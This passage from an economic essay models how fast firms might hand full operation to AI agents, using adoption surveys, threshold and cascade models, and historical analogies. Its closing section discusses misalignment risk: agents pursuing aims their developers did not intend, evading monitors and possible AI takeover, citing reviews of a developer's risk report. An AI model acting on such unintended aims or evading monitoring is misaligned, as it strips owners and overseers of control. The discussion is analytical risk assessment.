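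The estimate is one person's judgment of one company, and the author is very unsure about sales. It also assumes two more years of progress, so it doesn't show what today's agents could take over. The author believes most professions would go through what programmers have been through even if AI stopped improving now, but the argument relies partly on developers training models on new kinds of work, which is itself an improvement in ability.

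### How many businesses use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses, and since late 2025 it has asked whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. The share that had used it rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Averaged over the latest six surveys, the share was 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49, the retailer's size (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). Older figures are lower partly because the Bureau used to ask only about AI in producing goods and services.

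If the doubling time was 3.6 months throughout, agents' time horizon grew more than sevenfold between those two surveys, while the share of firms using AI grew by about two fifths. A share that starts at 17% can't rise sevenfold, so the two growth rates aren't strictly comparable. But three quarters of businesses reported no use at all, even though any of them could have had a model draft a letter. Limited model capability can't be the main reason they don't use AI for simple assistance, though a small café may reasonably see little need for it.

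Surveys that count differently give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI. But the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, which are smaller changes than most executives would expect if they were planning to hand operations over to AI.

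The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their total employment in the previous six months. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* reports that 18% of firms used AI in the survey from November 2025 to February 2026, and that two thirds of those mainly used it to help people with their tasks. According to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), 2.3% of businesses reported that AI increased their employment, 2.0% that it decreased it and 95.7% that it made no difference. If only firms that used AI could report an effect, about one in nine of them cut jobs and one in eight added them.

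We can learn little about full AI operation from these figures, because a firm counts as a user whether an employee asked for one paragraph or agents ran all of customer service. It would be more useful to ask firms which functions could continue for a month if the staff stopped work. The Census figures still show that most firms have not got far with assistance, the first stage of handover. However, they were collected too early to reflect what the best agents of late 2026 can do.

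### When reluctance is sensible

The two thought experiments treat ability and adoption as separate, but an owner may reasonably be reluctant to use agents because they are unreliable. Suppose the retailer makes 1,000 large refunds a year, and agents get 3% of them wrong at an average cost of $400. Those errors would cost $12,000 a year. Having an employee spend three minutes checking each refund would cost $1,500, so the owner is right to require approval if the checks catch most errors. A survey might count this requirement as resistance to AI, and the thought experiment that removes every obstacle would remove it even though it saves the firm money.

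Now suppose a new model reduces the error rate to 0.3%. The errors would cost $1,200, slightly less than the checks, so the approvals would no longer be worthwhile. If the owner still requires approvals a year later, adoption has become the constraint, although the rule is the same and the owner may give the same reason for it.

An outsider could tell the cases apart by offering to insure the owner against the agents' mistakes at a price that covers the expected losses. An owner who accepts and drops the approvals was worried about unpredictable losses. One who turns down cheap insurance probably has other reasons, such as loyalty to the staff. If no insurer will make a reasonable offer, the agents may be too unreliable, or they may be too new for anyone to know. In that last case, the obstacle is a lack of evidence, which neither a better model nor a willing owner can immediately supply.

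An agent's ability also depends partly on how the firm using it is organised. Anthropic's office shop lost less money once its agent had proper records and a rule about checking costs. The same model would do worse at a firm whose buyer remembers prices instead of recording them. A firm that has never tried to reorganise therefore doesn't know how much of its agents' weakness comes from the way it is organised.

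### New firms and missing jobs

If slowness to change were all that held firms back, new firms built around agents should already be beating older ones, because their founders have no staff to dismiss and no old software to replace. Yotzov and colleagues found higher AI use among younger firms. If new agent-based firms took 5% of older firms' remaining business each year, they would have about 40% of the market after ten years, even if no older firm changed.

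Newcomers can't avoid every obstacle, however. Educating Silicon argues that a company with almost no employees can't depend on dealings between people, physical labour or information that AI can't access, such as what is said in a corridor chat. At first, that leaves only very simple digital businesses. More complicated ones also have to sell to firms that still want to talk to a person, so some firms may wait for others to change first.

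Skyfall's three businesses are simple and digital, but their owner still approves the most important decisions. This suggests that limited agent capability holds back even firms with few old habits to overcome. The evidence is weak, because a cautious owner might keep some approvals for the first year even with capable agents. If agent-run firms of this kind still need those approvals in 2028, after two more years of better models, anyone who argues that capability holds firms back will have to explain why.

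A fall in hiring is a much worse sign of handover. The retailer might leave a departing marketing assistant's job unfilled because the other three write faster with AI, because sales are poor, or because the owner expects agents to do the job next year. In every case people still direct the marketing. Pointy's former head would have postponed hiring a finance specialist, and in that case AI might run the missing employee's function alone. But the same person would have kept 11 of 12 engineers even if agents wrote most of the code. Employment can therefore fall without any handover, or stay level while agents take over a lot of work.

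### Obstacles as higher thresholds

Liability, regulation and the cost of reorganising can each raise the ability a firm requires, so they can be compatible with a theory of ability thresholds. Suppose a court ruling made the retailer pay ten times as much for each wrong answer about brakes. To keep its expected losses the same, it would need agents that make a tenth as many errors. If the hazard rate is constant, errors on short tasks halve each time the time horizon doubles, so a tenfold cut takes 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10). At 3.6 months per doubling, the ruling would delay handing that work to agents by about a year.

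Reorganising has a similar effect. If it cost the retailer $300,000 and the owner wanted the money back within two years, the annual saving from replacing all 20 people would fall from $900,000 to $750,000. The owner could then accept a fall in sales of at most 21%, rather than 26%, so would have to wait for slightly better agents.

By this measure, many obstacles that sound formidable would delay adoption by only months if AI keeps improving at its current pace, and by years if it slows down. This is a reason to doubt that ordinary caution could hold back capable agents for decades. But some obstacles can't be measured this way. A shopkeeper who won't talk to a machine may not care how good it is, and a law that requires a human to make the decision applies however few errors the AI makes.

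## Whether thresholds make the change abrupt

An agent can take over a job suddenly once it is good enough to do it. At the bicycle-parts retailer, delivery questions could pass from the staff to agents in an afternoon, even if the agents had been improving steadily for years. An economy has many firms, each with many such thresholds, so how suddenly it changes depends on how far apart the thresholds are and on whether one firm's handover makes others more likely.

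### One task and one firm

A firm reaches full AI operation only when agents can take over the last function that people still perform. Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model of production, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, helps explain why a single function can matter so much. In the model, the whole production process fails if any one step does, as David Autor explains in a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022).

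Suppose the retailer has 20 functions and an order succeeds only if all of them go right. If agents perform each function properly 99% of the time, 82% of orders succeed (0.99^20). At 95%, only 36% do. If agents manage 99% at 19 functions but 50% at the last, 41% of orders succeed. The owner would then gain far more from assigning a person to that function than from improving any of the others.

In this model, steady progress at each function can look sudden for the firm as a whole. If agents' errors halve every 3.6 months, the recent doubling time of the time horizon, each function's success rate rises from 80% to almost 99% in about 14 months, while the share of successful orders rises from 1% to 78%. An owner who tried agents on the whole shop once a year might see them fail on almost every order one year and complete most of them the next.

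Few shops are this fragile. A bookkeeping mistake rarely spoils an order for brakes, and a supplier may question an odd purchase before shipping it. The change will look less sudden at firms that can absorb more errors.

### Why a firm may automate many tasks at once

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply Kremer's idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply. They show that a firm may need to automate several tasks together, even if the machines improve smoothly.

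The retailer's 20 functions illustrate this, with invented prices. Suppose an AI tool raises one function's reliability from 95% to 99% and costs 2% of what the shop would earn if every order succeeded. One tool raises the share of successful orders by only 1.5 percentage points, so it isn't worth buying alone. All 20 raise the share by 46 points and cost 40% of those maximum earnings, so they are worth buying together. Each tool adds more than the one before it, so the owner should buy either none or all of them. The owner would switch from none to all when the price of a tool fell below about 2.3%.

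Checking can have a similar effect. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a series of steps. When agents do several steps in a row, a person checks only the final result, so adding a step requires no extra checking, though it makes the chain more likely to fail.

Suppose a customer complaint involves five steps that each take an employee six minutes, and checking an agent's result takes eight minutes however many steps it covers. The agent starts again after a failure, and its running cost is negligible. Giving it a single step never saves time, because the check takes longer than the step. If the agent succeeds at 75% of steps, the employee should still do everything by hand. At 76%, giving the agent four steps in a row takes the least employee time, and at 79%, giving it all five does. An improvement of four percentage points therefore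 moves all five steps from the employee to the agent.

Demirer and colleagues found some support for this in data on occupations. Steps that people gave to AI tended to be next to each other, and people used AI less in jobs where the steps suited to AI were scattered. But a language model supplied the order of the steps in each job, and the data cover how people use AI in their jobs rather than how whole firms reorganise.

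Individual firms sometimes make large changes all at once. *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that in early 2026 the payments company Block announced it was cutting its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000 because AI tools meant it needed fewer workers. This is the company's own explanation, and a firm that had hired too many people would have a reason to give it. Block also kept thousands of employees, so the cut was an abrupt move towards heavier use of AI but left the company far from full AI operation. Demirer and colleagues' chains also fall short of full AI operation, since a person checks the end of each one.

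### From one firm to an economy

Even if each firm changes abruptly, the economy changes slowly if firms change at different times. The threshold spread measures, in doublings of the time horizon, how much firms differ in the AI ability they require. If the spread is one doubling, about two thirds of firms require a time horizon between half and twice the typical one.

Assume that firms' thresholds follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, that the time horizon doubles every d months, and that firms hand over as soon as agents reach their threshold. The 10% and 90% points of a normal distribution are 2.56 standard deviations apart, so the time from 10% of firms to 90% is

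2.56 × σ × d

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, this is about nine months if the threshold spread is one doubling and about 46 months if it is five doublings. The table also gives results for the 207-day doubling time that METR measured from 2019 to 2025, and for half the current doubling time in case progress accelerates.

| Threshold spread | d = 1.8 months | d = 3.6 months | d = 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|
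| 1 doubling | 5 months | 9 months | 17 months |
| 2 doublings | 9 months | 18 months | 35 months |
| 3 doublings | 14 months | 28 months | 52 months |
| 5 doublings | 23 months | 46 months | 87 months |

The model therefore predicts a sudden change only if the thresholds are close together relative to the pace of progress.

Nobody has measured the threshold spread. With a spread of five doublings, the firm at the 90% point would require a time horizon about 7,000 times as long as the firm at the 10% point. Firms that do very different work could easily be that far apart, because METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work. Online shops of similar size are probably much closer together, because they do much the same work.

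Firms could also become ready for full AI operation at more similar times because each must wait for its last function. Suppose each firm has 20 functions whose thresholds vary independently, with a standard deviation of two doublings. Agents would take about 18 months to go from being ready for 10% of all functions to being ready for 90%. But a firm's own threshold is the highest of its 20, and the highest of 20 random draws varies less than a single draw. Going from 10% to 90% of firms would therefore take only about ten months, although agents would be ready for the typical firm 13 months later than for the typical function. Few firms would be ready for a long time, and then most would become ready fairly quickly. This depends on firms having similar mixtures of easy and hard functions, which is doubtful for firms as different as a hospital and a bookshop.

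Firms also take different lengths of time to act once agents are ready. Suppose the threshold spread is only one doubling, but firms delay by five years on average, with a standard deviation of two years. If the delays are independent of the thresholds, going from 10% to 90% of firms takes about 62 months, almost all of it because of variation in the delays. Slow and uneven adoption can therefore make the change gradual even if agents' ability alone would have made it sudden.

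Demirer and colleagues reach a compatible result for the whole economy. In their model, each firm follows a rigid recipe and reorganises in jumps. But firms use the same AI in different ways, so total output can respond smoothly as they substitute AI for labour.

### What could bunch the thresholds

In the formula, the time horizon rises smoothly, but developers release models one at a time. For example, the measured 50% time horizon rose by about 1.2 doublings from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. If an increase of that size fell in the middle of the distribution and the threshold spread were one doubling, agents would become good enough for 44% of all firms on the day of the release. With a spread of five doublings, the figure would be 9%.

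A larger jump is possible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. If thousands of firms were waiting for the same ability, such as reliably noticing that an experiment or a supplier's invoice looks wrong, one model with that ability could make them all ready for full AI operation at once.

Some savings, such as the cost of the office, appear only when the last person leaves. They make the last step to full AI operation larger at each firm, but they don't make different firms take it at the same time.

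Competition can make firms switch at closer to the same time by making delay expensive, which matters if delays are the main reason their switching dates differ. It may have little effect on the thresholds. In the earlier example, a rival's price cut raised the largest drop in sales the retailer's owner could accept from 26% to only 30%. If lost sales are proportional to agents' errors, that lowers the retailer's threshold by only about a fifth of a doubling. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that agents might reduce the years companies usually need to build new ways of working, in which case delays would shrink as AI improved.

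Common technical standards could remove delays for many firms at once. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that smooth improvements mostly change the content of jobs smoothly, while standardised interfaces can cause abrupt reorganisation. If all bicycle-parts suppliers agreed on one format for orders, agents at every shop could start buying that day without learning each supplier's website. Agents' test scores would not predict this change.

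### Firms that wait for one another

Some firms can't hand over fully to AI until the firms they deal with do too. The former head of Pointy, writing at Educating Silicon, describes how this might change in sales. At first a company's agent calls shopkeepers, who dislike it. Other companies copy the idea, and shopkeepers get so many calls that they use agents to screen them. Eventually the seller's agent deals with the buyer's agent, which recommends products to a person and later buys them itself. Similarly, a founder raising money has to meet investors in person while investors are people, but could send an agent once AI made the fund's decisions.

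The author expects this process to take many years and compares it to water freezing, which starts in a few favourable places and leaves most of the water liquid for a long time. But the waiting that slows early handovers can make later ones fast, because each firm that changes removes an obstacle for others.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) shows how much the outcome can depend on a few individuals. In his model, a person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person does. One example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 throws a stone, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end with one participant, even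 though the average threshold would be almost the same.

The people in this example could instead be firms, each waiting for a certain number of others to hand over operations to agents. An observer who saw only one firm run by agents might conclude that the other 99 were far from ready, when all they lacked was one firm willing to go second. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives an even starker example, in which everyone in a group would act as soon as one other person did, but nobody acts because nobody will go first.

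They also show that real groups may be less fragile than this. In their simulations, people sometimes act before reaching their threshold, or hold back after reaching it. At one setting, this happened about 3% of the time on average, which was enough to remove most of the unpredictability Granovetter had found. It could also start a movement that no one would otherwise have begun. The effect was stronger in larger groups. Among millions of firms, some enthusiast will probably hand over too early, so the rest are unlikely to wait long for a pioneer. Neither study tested its model on real crowds or firms, though, and a pioneer that goes bankrupt could discourage others.

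The two kinds of threshold can be combined. Let s be the share of firms that have handed over and a the distance, in doublings, by which agents' time horizon exceeds the average firm's threshold. Suppose a firm's threshold falls in proportion to s, and would be b doublings lower if every other firm had handed over. Then

s = Φ((a + bs) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for a shows that going from 10% to 90% requires 2.56σ − 0.8b doublings of the time horizon instead of 2.56σ. The illustration below uses a doubling time of 3.6 months and assumes that firms react at once.

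| Threshold spread (σ) | No influence (b = 0) | b = 2 doublings | b = 4 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling | 9 months | 3.5 months | Sudden jump |
| 2 doublings | 18 months | 13 months | 7 months |
| 5 doublings | 46 months | 40 months | 35 months |

The share of firms jumps when b is more than about 2.5 times σ. At the centre of a normal distribution, lowering every threshold brings in firms at a rate of about 40% of the total per standard deviation, so above that ratio each firm that hands over brings in more than one other. In the top right-hand case, the share rises gradually to 17%, then goes to 99% as fast as firms can act, with no further improvement in AI.

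If the influence of other firms is worth four doublings, a firm could manage with agents whose time horizon is a sixteenth as long once all the others have handed over to AI as it would need if none had. That is conceivable for a seller whose agents now have to persuade shopkeepers by telephone but might later just submit prices to the shopkeepers' agents. It is less likely for a firm whose hardest problem is deciding which brake parts are safe. Each firm also waits mainly for its own customers and suppliers, so one industry might change quickly while others wait. Similar firms that deal mostly with each other are the most likely to hand over at the same time, which is roughly how Critch's Production Web begins.

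### The mechanical reaper

Economic historians have argued over a similar threshold in American farming. Inventors patented mechanical reapers in the 1830s, but farmers in the Midwest bought few before the 1850s. In 1966 Paul David explained the delay by farm size. A reaper cost the same each year whether it cut 10 acres or 100, while the wages it saved rose with the acreage. The threshold was therefore

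annual cost of the reaper / wages saved per acre

For example, a reaper that cost $30 a year and saved 75 cents an acre (invented figures) would be worthwhile on farms with more than 40 acres of grain. David estimated that the actual threshold fell from about 46 acres to about 35 in the mid-1850s, mainly because labour became more expensive relative to the machine. As the threshold fell and farmers planted more grain, more and more farms crossed it and reaper sales grew quickly.

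This is the threshold-spread model with thresholds measured in acres instead of doublings. It produced a rush of sales in one decade, after about two decades of slow sales, without a sudden breakthrough in the machine.

Alan Olmstead objected in 1975 that the threshold was calculated as if each farmer needed a separate reaper. Farmers often bought one jointly, or paid a neighbour to cut their grain. Two farms with 20 acres each could together pass a threshold of 35 acres. If farmers could share, the size of a single farm can't explain why they waited to adopt the reaper. Olmstead gave more weight to the machines, which were unreliable at first and improved a great deal.

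Both arguments matter for AI. A shop with 20 employees can already rent the same AI model as a bank, so a firm doesn't have to be large enough to cover the cost of developing one. The cost of reorganising is more like the price of a reaper, because the retailer would spend about as much on connecting agents to its stock records whether it sold $1 million of parts a year or $10 million. But a service company could do that work once and offer agent-run bookkeeping or buying to hundreds of shops, as the farmer with a reaper harvested for the neighbours. Small firms might then hand over to agents years earlier than we would predict from a threshold calculated for each firm alone.

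Olmstead's reply also shows a difficulty in testing threshold models. David's explanation fitted the growth in sales well, but Olmstead could attribute much of that growth to better machines. If agent-run firms became common in 2028, the timing alone wouldn't show whether agents had passed an ability threshold, reorganisation had become cheaper, or firms had stopped waiting for one another.

### Human work that gains value

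The case for gradual change is strongest within firms. Demirer and colleagues note that AI's performance can differ sharply even between neighbouring steps of the same job. A firm can therefore hand over the steps that agents do well and keep people for the rest. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, describes how the driverless taxi company Waymo first opened its service within marked areas of suburban Phoenix, where the roads were new and the weather sunny. Driving there gave the company data to prepare for harder conditions. A bicycle retailer could likewise let agents settle complaints about inner tubes before complaints about brakes.

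The work that people keep may also become more valuable. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, automating one task gives the worker more time for the others, so the worker does them better. An example with invented figures shows how this raises the last threshold. Suppose the retailer's buyer divides the week equally among four tasks, output is the product of the four tasks' qualities, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it. An agent can do any of the tasks at a fixed quality, measured against the buyer's original standard.

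| Task handed over | Quality the agent needs | If extra time helps less |
|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 65% |
| Second | 59% | 77% |
| Third | 100% | 100% |
| Fourth | 400% | 200% |

The first agent can be worse than the buyer, because the buyer can spend the freed time improving the other three tasks. By the end, the buyer spends the whole week on one task and does it four times as well as before, so an agent must be at least that good to replace the buyer without lowering quality. The right-hand column assumes quality rises only with the square root of the time spent.

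The table overstates the obstacle in two ways. It leaves out the buyer's salary, which the owner would save only after the fourth task, and it assumes that the buyer can always make good use of more time. A shop with six suppliers needs only a limited amount of negotiation. In that case, there may be less work left and fewer people needed to do it, as Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* explains of jobs in general. Gans also points out that full automation makes the worker's position less predictable, because the firm gains an alternative to the worker even as the worker's contribution becomes more valuable.

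Some of the same models predict gains that arrive late. *Workflows and Automation* considers tasks that teach a worker something useful for related tasks. For example, a shop's buyer may learn which parts are faulty by answering complaints. If an agent answers the complaints while the buyer still chooses the stock, the shop may lose because the buyer no longer learns about the faults. Automating the first few tasks in such a group therefore adds little or nothing to output, while automating the rest adds more. A firm could see almost no benefit for years and then have a good reason to automate the remaining tasks quickly.

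Wages could follow a similar path. One illustration in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) assumes plentiful capital. In it, wages grow until machines do about 80% of tasks, and once the share reaches about 83%, they start to fall, eventually by about 85%. The chart plots wages against the share of tasks that machines do, not against time, so a steep fall on it need not be sudden. If that share rose by one percentage point a year, the fall would be slow enough to see coming.

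Economic output may also change less than the work that produces it. *How to AI?*, by pushandutt, describes simulations by Jones and Tonetti in which income per person stays only modestly above its earlier trend for quite a while, because a shrinking set of tasks still needs people. This is a reason to expect slow growth during a handover, but it doesn't show how fast firms will lose their staff. Governments that watched only GDP could miss a large shift in who was running companies.

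### What the speed means for human direction

If task horizons keep doubling at the current rate and firms do not influence one another, the share of firms under full AI operation would rise from 1% to 50% in about eight months with a threshold spread of one doubling, and in about three and a half years with a spread of five. Legislatures usually need more than eight months to pass a law on a new subject, and a removal test at a single firm takes a year. Three and a half years would leave time for both.

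The share of agent-run firms would be a poor warning sign before a cascade. In the case where the share jumps from 17% to 99%, it would take less than three months to rise from 1% to 17%. Regulators would learn more by asking firms what they are waiting for before they hand operations to agents. If thousands said they would do so once their suppliers did, a single large supplier could start the cascade.

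A slow handover is safer in some ways, but it can be harder to reverse. After a nine-month handover, most former employees would still remember how to do their jobs and could return if the agents failed, but after a four-year one, many would have retired or learned another trade. The extra time helps people keep control only if some of them continue to practise the work.

Speed matters most if the agents turn out to have aims of their own. Anthropic judged in its August 2026 report that its models as of July posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and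 alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was relatively light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

As agents approach the thresholds for handover, their limited capability becomes a weaker reason to expect them to be safe. The abilities needed to run a firm for a year without help, such as keeping to a plan, handling money and dealing with unexpected obstacles, would also help a misaligned agent do harm. The match isn't exact. Running a parts shop requires no skill at evading monitors, and an agent could pass the retailer's threshold and still be too weak to threaten anyone beyond its customers. But an owner who waits until agents are capable enough to run the firm can't then rely on their limitations for safety. Skorburg makes a related argument that unreliability protects against an AI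 takeover only for now.

It's also hard to tell how long it will last. In a separate November assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it's hard to set even a bound on the risk over the next few months with confidence, because AI that improves AI might suddenly produce far more capable systems.

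If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the agents on sale when a six-month safety assessment is published will have more than three times the time horizon of the agents it tested. If the verdict was based mainly on capability, firms would need a new assessment before applying it to the newer agents. A large spread in firms' thresholds would give evaluators more time to test safeguards at the early firms before most others followed, but it would not slow the agents' improvement.
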